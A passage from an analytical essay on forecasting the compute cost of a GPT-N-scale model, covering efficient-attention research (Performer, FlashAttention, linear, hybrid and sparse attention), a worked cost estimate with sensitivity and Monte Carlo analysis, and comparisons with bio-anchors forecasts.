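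The table gives results for the sizes at which both designs were trained. Compute is for one forward pass, with the small Transformer's compute set to 1.

| Model | Parameters | Compute per pass | Loss | GLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | 16 million | 0.33 | 2.47 | 69.3 | 73.6 |
| Transformer, small | 60 million | 1 | 2.02 | 78.1 | 81.9 |
| Transformer, base | 223 million | 3.1 | 1.75 | 83.8 | 86.3 |
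| Transformer, large | 738 million | 9.3 | 1.61 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
| Performer, tiny | 16 million | 0.31 | 2.88 | 50.5 | 15.0 |
| Performer, small | 61 million | 0.95 | 2.44 | 57.8 | 31.1 |
| Performer, base | 224 million | 2.9 | 2.23 | 61.4 | 37.8 |
| Performer, large | 739 million | 8.9 | 2.16 | 62.4 | 30.8 |

At the base and large sizes, the Performer used 4 to 5% fewer FLOP than the Transformer and ran 22 to 26% faster. Speed improved more than FLOP fell, as one would expect if attention uses chips less efficiently than the rest of the model.

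But the Performer learned much less. According to Tay and colleagues, scaling from base to large improved the Transformer's loss by 8.4% and the Performer's by only 2.7%. (The rounded losses in the table give 8.0% and 3.1%.) The small Transformer reached a lower loss than the large Performer using about a ninth of the compute per pass. Even the tiny Transformer beat the large Performer on GLUE, using a twenty-seventh of the compute.

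Interpolating between the Transformers' losses gives a rough estimate of the compute a Transformer would have needed to match each Performer. The small Performer used about 2.7 times that amount, the base one 4.9 times and the large one 13 times. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so these ratios also apply to the whole pretraining run. In this experiment, the Performer's compute-equivalent gain was well below 1 and fell as model size increased.

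The base Performer had a lower loss than the tiny Transformer (2.23 against 2.47), but after fine-tuning it scored 8 points lower on GLUE and only about half as high on SQuAD. Finnveden assumes that models with the same loss perform about equally well. That may be reasonable within GPT-3's family, but it clearly fails between these two architectures, so comparing losses can make an architecture look better than it is on the tasks he wanted to forecast.

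This experiment's results may not generalise to every Performer. Tay and colleagues tested a simplified variant whose features come from ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Unlike the original design, this variant doesn't approximate the weights of standard attention. The models were also encoder-decoders, in which one network reads the input and another writes the output, while GPT-style models use a single network for both. The setup followed T5, an earlier Google model trained on sequences of 512 tokens, which are far too short for the Performer's main advantage to matter. All the architectures also shared an optimiser and learning-rate schedule. Chen and colleagues later saw an architecture's growing advantage disappear when they gave it the standard transformer's settings, so better tuning might have helped the Performer too.

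The standard Transformer improved faster with compute than the Performer and all the other architectures, both in loss and in performance after fine-tuning, although some of the others did better at particular sizes. Tay and colleagues advised developers to be cautious about using a design that drastically changes attention for an expensive training run.

### Computing exact attention faster

In the same year, Tri Dao and colleagues released FlashAttention, a program that speeds up standard attention without approximating it. An AI chip has a large memory that is slow to read and a small, fast one next to its arithmetic circuits. A straightforward attention program writes all the token-to-token scores to the slow memory, reads them back to exponentiate them, and reads them again to average the values, so the circuits are idle for much of this time.

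FlashAttention loads a block of queries, keys and values into the fast memory and carries out all the steps there. The difficulty is that attention divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, which the program doesn't know until it has seen the last block. It therefore keeps running totals and divides at the end. In the earlier example with weights of 4, 7 and 9 and values of 10, 20 and 30, suppose the first block contains two tokens and the second contains one:

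| Block | Sum of weights | Sum of weights times values |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1 and 2 | 11 | 180 |
| Token 3 | 9 | 270 |
| Total | 20 | 450 |

The output is 450/20, or 22.5, exactly as before. The program also tracks the largest score so far and rescales its totals accordingly, because the exponentials could otherwise become too large for the chip's number format.

FlashAttention performs at least as many operations as standard attention, and slightly more in training, because it recomputes the attention weights during the backward pass instead of storing them. In the cost formula, it improves utilisation and therefore P, while an architecture that needs less compute would improve G. FlashAttention also made the Performer harder to justify, because an approximation now had to be faster than a much better implementation of exact attention.

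### Linear attention after the Performer

Research on linear attention continued, but the most successful later designs don't try to approximate the exponential. They treat the running total as a memory that the model can learn to manage. In the simplest version, the memory S is a table of numbers to which every token adds the product of its key and value:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad \text{output}_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

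Nothing ever leaves this memory, so old entries interfere with new ones. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes Lightning Attention, which the Chinese company MiniMax used. This design multiplies the old memory by a fixed number γ below 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, a token's contribution falls to 37% of its original size after 100 more tokens.

A more selective method is the delta rule. Before it stores a value, it checks what the memory already returns for that key and adds only the difference:

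$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t \left(v_t - S_{t-1}^{\top} k_t\right)^{\top}$$

The number β, between 0 and 1, controls how completely the new value replaces the old one. If the memory returns 20 for a key of length 1 whose new value is 30, the simple rule would make it return 50, while the delta rule with β = 1 would make it return 30. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines the delta rule with a separate rate of forgetting for each feature of the key. The paper comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models.

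Linear attention's memory has a fixed size, so it can't keep every detail of a long text. Developers therefore build hybrids, in which most layers use linear attention and a few use standard ("full") attention. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared six kinds of linear attention at five ratios of linear to full layers, using 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Ordinary language modelling hardly depended on the ratio, but recall of specific information improved with more full-attention layers, particularly when there were fewer than three linear layers for each full one. As with the Performer, comparing losses alone would have understated how much linear attention hurt performance. The linear designs that worked best on their own were not necessarily the best in hybrids.

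Two other approaches keep the ordinary attention weights but compute fewer of them. With a sliding window, each token attends only to the most recent tokens, for example the last few thousand. With sparse attention in the narrower sense, the model selects which earlier tokens to attend to, however far back they are.

### The best case for a training gain

Moonshot AI has published the clearest evidence that a linear hybrid can improve training. Kimi Linear has three linear layers for each full one. The team trained five sizes of a full-attention model, with carefully tuned settings, and compared them with hybrids that used the same settings. The models activated 0.65 to 1.7 billion parameters per token, and the runs took roughly 1.5 × 10²⁰ to 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. *Kimi Linear* gives these fits, with compute C in petaFLOPS-days:

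$$L_{\text{full}} = 2.3092\, C^{-0.0536}, \qquad L_{\text{hybrid}} = 2.2879\, C^{-0.0527}$$

The team summarises the hybrid's advantage as a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.16. That gain would lower the low end of Finnveden's likely cost range from $130 billion to $112 billion.

However, the hybrid's exponent is slightly smaller, so its advantage shrinks as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives a gain of about 1.19 × C^(−0.017). The curves cross at 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly eight times GPT-3's training compute. At 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the hybrid would need about 17% more compute than full attention. That estimate extrapolates a difference of less than 2% between two exponents over more than seven orders of magnitude, so it is no reason to expect a real disadvantage. The Kimi team also expects that tuning the hybrid's settings would improve its curve. But the fits don't support a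 gain that grows with scale, which Gundlach and colleagues found for the move from LSTMs to transformers.

The team then trained larger models on 1.4 trillion tokens each, with 48 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active per token. The hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and the full-attention model scored 47.2. On RULER, which tests recall from texts of up to 128,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 84.3 and the full-attention model 81.3. The paper's tables show the full-attention model ahead on two of the long-context tests, LongBench v2 (36.1 against 35.0) and Frames (60.5 against 58.8), and on a few tests after fine-tuning, although the abstract claims an advantage for the hybrid on every task.

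Each of these runs used about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of what GPT-3 used. Moonshot has since used the same kind of attention in a much larger model, which *Kimi K3* (2026) describes as having 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and a context of a million tokens. Three quarters of its attention layers are linear, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Moonshot reports that K3 trained about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. That gain also reflects new connections between layers, a sparser mixture-of-experts design and better data, and Moonshot doesn't say how much of it comes from attention.

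### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax had a worse experience with linear hybrids. Its MiniMax-Text-01 model alternated Lightning Attention with full attention and appeared to match full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time. But the company went back to full attention in every layer for its next generation, M2. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained the decision in October 2025.

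Sun writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the hybrid's weakness at reasoning that combines several pieces of information became clear only at a larger scale. His team developed simpler tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But nobody knew whether those tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses the tests missed. The harder the task, the more compute a team needs to detect a difference between hybrid and full attention, which uses up some of the compute that efficient attention is supposed to save.

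His other reason was software. Many linear designs spent much of their time waiting for memory, even in training, so reducing the number of operations didn't necessarily shorten a run. They were also more sensitive to rounding errors and lacked good support for reusing earlier work when many requests began with the same text. Sun thought these problems were solvable.

MiniMax also tried sliding windows for M2. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares full attention with a hybrid that used windows for some of its attention. The last three rows below show how the models performed as agents on multi-step tasks after fine-tuning.

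| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH, competition problems | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom customer service | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench, retail customer service | 62.3 | 67.5 |

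The hybrid did just as well on short tasks but much worse on some long ones. This weakness would have made little difference to Finnveden's forecast, because GPT-3's benchmarks all fit into 2,048 tokens, so a design that fails only on long texts could still score near the maximum. But at that length, attention uses so little compute in a model like GPT-3 that there is hardly any to save, and companies that want to sell a model for longer tasks can't accept the worse performance.

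Other developers have had better results with sliding windows. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, finds that such a hybrid can match or surpass full attention if the model can learn to give little or no attention to any token. MiniMax tried a related remedy, and Sun denies that the lack of this ability caused MiniMax's problem. He suspects that his team introduced the windows too late, because the model had already learned with full attention, and the parts that retrieve distant information form early in pretraining and are hard to change later. If he is right, MiniMax's result applies mainly to converting an existing model.

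### From full to sparse attention

MiniMax didn't keep full attention for long either. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, June 2026), which Sun co-wrote, presents the design that the company uses in its M3 model.

Each layer divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small additional network, the index, scores every earlier token against the current one and gives each block the highest score of any token in it. The layer uses these scores to select 16 blocks, always including the one that contains the current token, and computes ordinary attention over them. Each token therefore attends to at most 2,048 tokens, the length of GPT-3's whole context. In a longer text, the selection can differ for every token.

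The next-token loss can't train the index directly, because a block is either selected or not. Lai and colleagues instead train the index to match the attention weights that the main part of the layer gives to the selected tokens. The model uses full attention at the start of training so that the index doesn't begin with random selections.

They tested the design on a 109-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens, and report that it performed on par with full attention. At a context of one million tokens, the design reduced attention compute per token by a factor of 28.4.

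The saving can't grow indefinitely, since the index still looks at every earlier token. Lai and colleagues' formula for the compute, together with the factor of 28.4, implies that the index costs about a thirty-second of full attention. For a context of n tokens, the sparse design's share of the original attention compute is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{32} + \frac{4096}{n}$$

| Context length | Reduction in attention compute |
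|---|---|
| 32,000 | 6 times |
| 128,000 | 16 times |
| 1,000,000 | 28 times |
| No limit | 32 times |

So the compute this design needs still grows with the square of the context length, but with a much smaller constant. Unlike linear attention, the design keeps the keys and values of every earlier token available.

### What open models use now

Developers have not settled on one replacement for full attention. Lai and colleagues classify Alibaba's recent Qwen models as hybrids and recent DeepSeek models as sparse-attention models. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) describes another linear hybrid, Ring-Linear-2.0, which has a fixed rate of forgetting.

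| Model | Attention | Developer's account of its quality |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | Linear hybrid | Equal on standard tests, worse at complex reasoning at scale |
| MiniMax-M2 (2025) | Full | Chosen because no alternative reliably matched it |
| Kimi Linear (2025) | Linear hybrid | Better than full attention on most tests |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | Sliding-window hybrid | Equal to full attention or better |
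| MiniMax-M3 (2026) | Sparse | On par with full attention in a 109-billion-parameter test |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Linear hybrid | No separate result for attention |

None of these models uses the Performer's random features. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, surveyed 59 releases from 14 model families and compared 11 of the strongest open models. They found that hybrids are becoming more common, that developers haven't converged on one design, and that the strong models still rely on looking up individual tokens. They caution that this doesn't show which designs cause good performance. For example, a company that uses an unusual form of attention may succeed because its data are better. The evidence also comes almost entirely from open models and their own developers, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the attention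 in their strongest models.

### Savings in training and in use

The largest measured savings are in running models on long texts. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each new token it reads the keys and values of all earlier tokens, including the input, from memory. With long texts, storing these keys and values limits how many requests a chip can serve at once. Linear attention layers don't need this store, so a hybrid in which three of every four layers are linear reduces it by up to 75%.

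| Speedup over full attention at one million tokens | Reading the input | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear, one request at a time | 2.9 times | 2.2 times |
| Kimi Linear, using the freed memory for more requests | not given | 6.3 times |
| MiniMax Sparse Attention | 14.2 times | 7.6 times |

Kimi Linear was no faster than full attention at processing inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Most pretraining uses contexts of about this length or shorter. The Kimi team pretrained its models with a context of 4,096 tokens before a separate long-context stage. MiniMax trained M2 on 19.9 trillion tokens before extending the context from 8,000 to 192,000 tokens. It used another 9.3 trillion tokens for the final phase, which mixed short and long texts.

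Attention takes up a larger share of the compute in these models than in GPT-3 because they are mixtures of experts. M2 has 229.9 billion parameters but uses only 9.8 billion for each token, which greatly reduces the compute for the feed-forward part but not for comparing tokens. M2 has 62 layers with 48 query heads each. If each head is 128 numbers wide, comparing tokens adds about 32% to the rest of the compute at 8,192 tokens, and at 192,000 tokens it would take about 7.5 times as much compute as everything else. At GPT-3's width, it would add less than 6% at 8,192 tokens. A developer who trains a sparse model on long texts therefore has much more to gain from efficient attention than one who builds Finnveden's GPT-N, which uses all its parameters for every token.

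Generating text faster also reduces a training cost that Finnveden didn't consider. Developers now train models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes long answers to problems and learns from the ones that succeed. Generating these answers is the same kind of work as serving users, but its cost is part of the training budget. Finnveden estimated only the cost of pretraining, for which the best measured gain from replacing attention is still Kimi Linear's factor of 1.16.

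## Combining the assumptions and testing their weight

Every term in the cost formula either multiplies or divides, so a forecaster can work in powers of ten and just add and subtract. With the data penalty d and the compute-equivalent gain f included, the formula becomes

$$\log_{10} \text{cost} = \log_{10} C + \log_{10} d - \log_{10} f - \log_{10} P$$

On this scale, 0.3 is a factor of 2, 0.5 is a factor of about 3, and 1.5 is a factor of about 32. Using the same unit for changes in the benchmark target and in chip prices makes it easy to see which matters more.

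### A worked estimate

Finnveden's range of $100 billion to $1 trillion runs from 11 to 12 on this scale, with a midpoint of 11.5, or $316 billion. Suppose a developer starts the run five years later, at the end of 2025, and each of the other assumptions takes the middle of its range in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. Hardware then becomes ten times cheaper every 8.5 years, methods become one and a half orders of magnitude more efficient in five years, and worse data raises the cost by half an order of magnitude.

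| Step | Change | Running total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-N at 2020 prices, with 2020 methods | | 11.50 | $316 billion |
| Five years of cheaper hardware | −0.59 | 10.91 | $82 billion |
| Five years of better methods | −1.50 | 9.41 | $2.6 billion |
| Penalty for worse data | +0.50 | 9.91 | $8.2 billion |

The result is near the top of Finnveden's final range of $1 to 10 billion because it includes only five years of falling hardware prices. With ten years and everything else unchanged, the cost would be $2.1 billion. If we use actual late-2026 prices instead of the assumed rate, the cost is $7 to 9 billion for a developer who owns H100s and $12 to 17 billion for one who rents them.

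If the developer also replaced attention with something that cost nothing, the total would fall by less than 3% at GPT-3's width and context length. Comparing tokens at that size adds at most 2.8% to the $8.2 billion, for a total of $8.4 billion. At GPT-N's width, the saving would be only about $12 to 25 million.

### One assumption at a time

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest of the worked estimate fixed. The swing is the difference between the two resulting costs, in orders of magnitude. For the target score and the shape of the curve, the $8.2 billion estimate doesn't match a particular setting, so the table places it halfway between the two costs.

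| Assumption | Cheaper setting | Costlier setting | Cost of the run | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of training | 2030 | 2025 | $0.07 to 8 billion | 2.1 |
| Target score | 90% | 95% | $0.8 to 82 billion | 2.0 |
| Curve shape, for a target of 90% | Straight line | Sigmoid | $1.4 to 49 billion | 1.6 |
| Hardware rate | Tenfold in 3 years | Tenfold in 17 years | $0.7 to 16 billion | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic gain in five years | 100-fold | Tenfold | $2.6 to 26 billion | 1.0 |
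| Data penalty | None | Tenfold | $2.6 to 26 billion | 1.0 |
| Scaling-law constants | Finnveden's choice | Kaplan's other set | $8 to 41 billion | Up to 0.7 |
| Attention at 128,000 tokens, GPT-3's width | Free | Standard | $8 to 22 billion | Up to 0.4 |
| Attention at 2,048 tokens, GPT-3's width | Free | Standard | $8.2 to 8.4 billion | 0.01 |

The estimate of how much the choice of target matters comes from Finnveden's 2023 comment on his updated graphs, where he put 90% about one order of magnitude of compute away and 95% about three. Raising the target from 90% to 95% would therefore take about 100 times as much compute, which would cancel nearly all the savings from five years of cheaper hardware and better methods. Two people who agree about chips, algorithms and scaling laws could still give prices that differ a hundredfold if one counts 90% as "close to optimal" and the other requires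 95%.

The earlier example with two invented scores shows where this sensitivity comes from. If we solve the sigmoid for the loss and put the result into Finnveden's compute formula, the compute for a target score s is

$$C \propto \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{22.9/3.54} \approx \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{6.5}$$

Near a score of 100%, halving the remaining error roughly doubles s/(1 − s), which takes about 90 times as much compute. Going from 95% to 99% would take another 4.6 orders of magnitude, compared with only half an order of magnitude on the straight line through the same two scores.

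The target and the curve shape therefore can't be judged entirely separately. A table that varies one assumption at a time hides this, so here are all four combinations from the same example:

| Orders of magnitude above GPT-3's compute | Straight line | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Target of 90% | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Target of 95% | 3.5 | 6.7 |

The exact performance target matters much more if we assume a sigmoid than if we assume a straight line. Moving the target by five points changes the estimate by 0.6 orders of magnitude with the straight line, but by over two orders of magnitude with the sigmoid.

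The year has the largest swing, but it includes two of the other assumptions. Each year lowers the cost by 0.12 through cheaper hardware and 0.30 through better methods. The figure for 2030 depends on both trends continuing at the same pace, although Finnveden guessed at algorithmic progress only for the first five years. If methods stopped improving in 2025 and only hardware got cheaper, the run would cost $2.1 billion in 2030, and the swing would be 0.6.

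The assumption about attention matters least unless the context is long. Even then, the swing of 0.4 at 128,000 tokens is for a model as wide as GPT-3 whose program computes all the attention weights. At GPT-N's width, the swing is at most 0.08.

### All assumptions at once

The largest and smallest costs in the table each come from a single unusual assumption, but all the assumptions will be somewhat wrong, some too high and others too low. A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a random value for every input, adding the values, and repeating this thousands of times. One draw might give +0.6 for the target, −0.3 for the curve, +0.1 for the scaling constants, +0.8 for data, −0.5 for hardware and −1.2 for methods. Adding these to 11.5 gives 11.0, or $100 billion.

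The version below is only an illustration, which fixes the year at 2025 and treats every input as independent and normally distributed on the logarithmic scale. The intervals are judgements based on the ranges above, and readers who disagree with them can change them. We can calculate exactly what repeated random draws would converge on by adding the medians and adding the variances on that scale.

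| Input | Median | 80% interval | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target score | 0 | −1.0 to +1.0 | 43% |
| Curve shape | 0 | −0.8 to +0.8 | 27% |
| Algorithmic gain | −1.5 | −2.0 to −1.0 | 11% |
| Data penalty | +0.5 | 0 to +1.0 | 11% |
| Scaling-law constants | 0 | −0.35 to +0.35 | 5% |
| Hardware | −0.59 | −0.89 to −0.29 | 4% |
| Attention at 2,048 tokens | +0.006 | 0 to +0.012 | Under 0.01% |

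The median cost is about $8 billion, and the 80% interval runs from $240 million to $280 billion. The cost has a 31% chance of falling within Finnveden's final range of $1 to 10 billion, a 22% chance of falling below it, and an 18% chance of exceeding $100 billion. The median is a better summary than the mean, which is about $370 billion because of a few draws with enormous costs.

As a check, combining only the first, second and fifth inputs in the table gives an 80% probability that GPT-N needs roughly 4 to 7 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3. This fits Finnveden's view that four orders of magnitude might be enough, and that five to six are more likely than not to be enough.

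The combined interval's half-width is the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths. For these inputs it is 1.53, compared with about 3.5 if the half-widths were simply added. Because the half-widths are squared, the widest intervals dominate the result. The target's interval is a little more than three times as wide as the hardware interval, but it contributes eleven times as much variance.

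The shares of variance also show which input would be most worth knowing exactly. Inman and Hettinger (2023), in *BSM Sensitivity Analysis and Meta-Modeling Next Steps*, a briefing from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, use the term factor prioritisation for finding the input that would reduce the variance most if we fixed it at its true value. Knowing the future price of hardware exactly would hardly help here, since the top of the 80% interval would still be about 1,000 times the bottom. Fixing the target narrows the interval to between $0.6 billion and $120 billion, a factor of about 200. Unlike the price of hardware, the target is something forecasters can fix themselves, by stating which score they mean.

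The simulation takes the 2020 price of computation as known, which understates the uncertainty. Cottier and colleagues ran a similar simulation of past training runs. Their estimates were most sensitive to the price of a chip, which they knew to within a factor of 2 for GPUs and 4 for Google's TPUs, and to the number of chip-hours, known to within a factor of 3. Combining factors of 2 and 3 by the sum-of-squares rule gives 3.7, close to the factor of three or four they report for the amortised cost of GPU runs. For TPUs, which Google doesn't sell at a list price, their estimates are good only to within a factor of five.

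If we add their GPU uncertainty to the illustration, the 80% interval becomes $210 million to $320 billion. Uncertainty about a run's actual cost is a serious problem for someone studying a past model, but it barely matters here compared with the uncertainty about how large GPT-N has to be.

### Errors that distort the sum

The most common mistake when adding powers of ten is to count a gain twice. For example, subtracting the Performer's saving from the $1 to 10 billion range would do this.

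Chinchilla is easier to count twice because it can enter the estimate in two places. A forecaster can use its scaling law to calculate C, which lowers the compute directly, or keep the 2020 law and include Chinchilla in f with the other improvements since then. Measured rates of algorithmic progress that run to 2023 already include it. At the low end of Finnveden's likely range, doing both would count a factor of 3 to 17 twice, or 0.5 to 1.2 orders of magnitude. A forecaster can avoid this by giving C a date and counting algorithmic progress only from then. If C comes from a law published in 2022, a run in 2025 gets three years of progress, which is 0.9 orders of magnitude at the rate in the worked estimate, instead of the full 1.5.

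Hardware gains can also be counted twice. Karpathy's 600-fold reduction in the cost of training GPT-2 is 2.8 orders of magnitude, of which roughly 0.8 comes from cheaper computation. A forecast that attributes all 2.8 to better methods and then subtracts a hardware term double-counts that 0.8.

The gains from different improvements can also overlap. In Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, adding up the separate gains overstated the total by about 0.4 orders of magnitude, nearly as much as the allowance for worse data in the worked estimate. Adding up published savings from a new optimiser, a new architecture and a new data filter is likely to overstate the total too.

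Correlation between the errors changes the width of the interval but not the median. A method like the Chinchilla split saves compute but needs more text, so a large algorithmic gain may bring a large data penalty. The two would partly cancel, making the forecast more certain than the illustration suggests. Errors in the assumptions about hardware prices and algorithmic progress could either cancel or compound. A boom in AI research might both improve methods faster and make hardware cheaper sooner, but Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a model of how fast AI could come to automate most work, points out that heavy demand for AI chips could push their prices back up. If better methods create that demand, fast algorithmic progress would coincide with expensive hardware, as it seems to have done in 2026.

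A correlation of 0.5 between any two of the smaller inputs changes the interval only a little. A cause that affects nearly all the inputs could widen it much more. For instance, every input except hardware relies in some way on extrapolating from small models. In the extreme case where all the errors always pointed in the same direction, the half-widths would add up, and the 80% interval would run from about $3 million to $23 trillion.

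The same reliance on small models makes it risky to apply a measured gain to GPT-N unchanged. The gain from efficient attention shrinks as models get wider, while Chen and colleagues predict from their fits that their architecture's advantage will grow. It is better to use the measured value and widen the interval, because we don't know in advance whether a gain will grow or shrink.

Combining prices from different years or for different customers can cause errors. Renting computation has become 7 to 9 times cheaper since 2020 measured from Lohn and Musser's preferred cost for GPT-3, but only 1.9 to 2.6 times cheaper measured from Finnveden's price. Both figures are correct, but each applies only to its own starting price. Dividing Finnveden's $316 billion by 8 therefore gives an answer that is too low by about 0.55 orders of magnitude, nearly the size of the entire hardware term. Inflation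 matters less, since using Epoch AI's inflation-adjusted hardware trend instead of the unadjusted one for five years shifts the result by only 0.06 orders of magnitude.

### What other sensitivity analyses found

Published analyses of this kind mostly concern Ajeya Cotra's model, which estimates when someone will be able to afford the compute for an AI that transforms society. Finnveden instead estimates what a specified training run would cost. The two share their hardware and algorithm terms, but Cotra's model also requires a forecast of how much developers are willing to spend.

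Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the most detailed comparison. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, the XPT, with 169 participants. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Some of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these. Hadshar put their median answers into the model and left everything else unchanged.

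The last column below extends each pair of rates from 2025 to 2050 to show how much effective compute they add or remove. It isn't in Hadshar's comparison.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Effect of the superforecasters' value by 2050, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar, 2024–25 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | −0.7 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | −1.2 |
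| Cost of the largest run, 2024–25 | $1 billion | $35 million | −1.5 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | −2.1 |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | +0.9 to +2.6 |

With Cotra's inputs, the chance that the necessary compute is affordable by 2050 is about 46%. With the superforecasters' medians, it is about 20%, and the median date moves from around 2050 to around 2090. Their most optimistic inputs give 32% and their most pessimistic 7%. Hadshar found that spending growth accounts for more of the difference than any other input, and that the price of computation is also important. The cost forecast for GPT-N has no spending term, so spending growth affects only when somebody might pay Finnveden's price.

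The two figures in the first row also use different kinds of prices. Cotra's figure allows for the discounts that big companies get and is in 2020 dollars, while the tournament asked for a chip's retail price at release, in 2021 dollars. Hadshar thinks bulk discounts of a factor of two to three would explain most of the gap, but the figures differ by a factor of 5.4, so such discounts would explain about half of it on a logarithmic scale.

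Hadshar's comparison leaves out how much compute transformative AI needs, because the tournament had no question about it. A commenter objected that this is by far the most important input and the most subjective. He substituted a distribution he found reasonable, kept the rest of Cotra's numbers, and got a median of about 2030. The reply was that the objection is right, but that for anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution, the other inputs still move the median by some 40 years.

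Some indirect evidence supports the objection. Epoch AI's Direct Approach is a similar model, but it estimates the required compute from scaling laws, as Finnveden does, rather than from the brain. Its default inputs give a median date of 2036 for transformative AI. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' inputs give a 53% chance by 2070. In Cotra's model, their inputs give about 35% by that year. The different ways of estimating the required compute probably explain a good part of the gap, although the models also differ in other ways. The superforecasters' own forecast was only 3.75%, so they evidently didn't accept the assumptions of either model.

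*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares Cotra's inputs with what happened and attributes most of the error to a different input, algorithmic progress. It uses a 2025 report card by John Crox, who checked Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions against Epoch AI's measurements. The forecasts had effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, while Crox's figure is 10.7. They put algorithmic progress at 1.3 times a year, and Epoch AI put it at 3.0. On a logarithmic scale, that difference accounts for about three quarters of the annual gap, and it adds up to 1.8 orders of magnitude over five years. When Crox put the measured values into Davidson's model, its estimate for human-level AI moved to 2030.

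Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this input. She started from the image-recognition study that found a 44-fold gain, in which the required compute halved every 16 months, then assumed a slower rate, partly because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative AI. The retrospective attributes the error to the study's easy target. The smaller errors in the other inputs happened to be in the same direction. When errors line up this way, treating them as independent gives too narrow an interval.

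The rate of 3.0 is uncertain, though. Chen and colleagues' comparison with the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 implies a rate of about 1.6 times a year, which on a logarithmic scale is closer to Cotra's figure than to Epoch AI's. The retrospective makes a stronger case about how Cotra modelled the rate. It cites Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who had complained that her model used fixed values for price trends and algorithmic progress instead of distributions. Users could change these values by hand, but the model's probabilities didn't include the chance that they were wrong. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely.

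Hadshar found spending and hardware most important, while the retrospective found algorithmic progress most important, because they were measuring different things. A comparison between two forecasts can only identify inputs on which the forecasters disagree. Cotra and the superforecasters both forecast algorithmic progress well below the measured rate, so comparing their forecasts did little to show that the model would go wrong there.

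The illustration for GPT-N has the same weakness, since the shares of variance depend on the intervals chosen for the inputs. Its interval for algorithmic progress is Finnveden's guess from 2020. Replacing it with the 180-fold gain and wider range from the 2024 statistical study lowers the median cost from $8 billion to $1.4 billion and raises algorithmic progress's share of the variance from 11% to 21%. The target score still has the largest share, at 37%.

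## Checking the forecast against later models

Since 2020, developers have trained models with more than a thousand times GPT-3's compute, which is enough to test the lower part of Finnveden's range. He made the first two tests himself by adding newer models to his graphs in 2022 and 2023.

### Conditions for a fair test

A fair test uses the same benchmarks and kind of prompt as the forecast. Finnveden's curves describe few-shot scores. A model that sees only one worked example, or none, will usually score lower, which can make a correct forecast look too optimistic. The forecaster also has to fit the curve without the new scores, since a curve fitted to them will pass near them even if the method is bad.

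Testing Finnveden's curve requires compute estimates that don't come from benchmark scores, since otherwise the test would be circular. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, with 33 entries in mid-2025. Where it can, it calculates the compute from parameters and tokens, or from the chips and the length of the run. For many models, it infers the compute from benchmark scores instead. It fits a sigmoid from compute to score on each benchmark, finds the compute that matches the model's score, and takes the median over all benchmarks. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The list's figures for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were estimated this way, so they can't be used to test the curve. The figure for GPT-4 comes from its hardware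 and training time, so it is suitable for the test.

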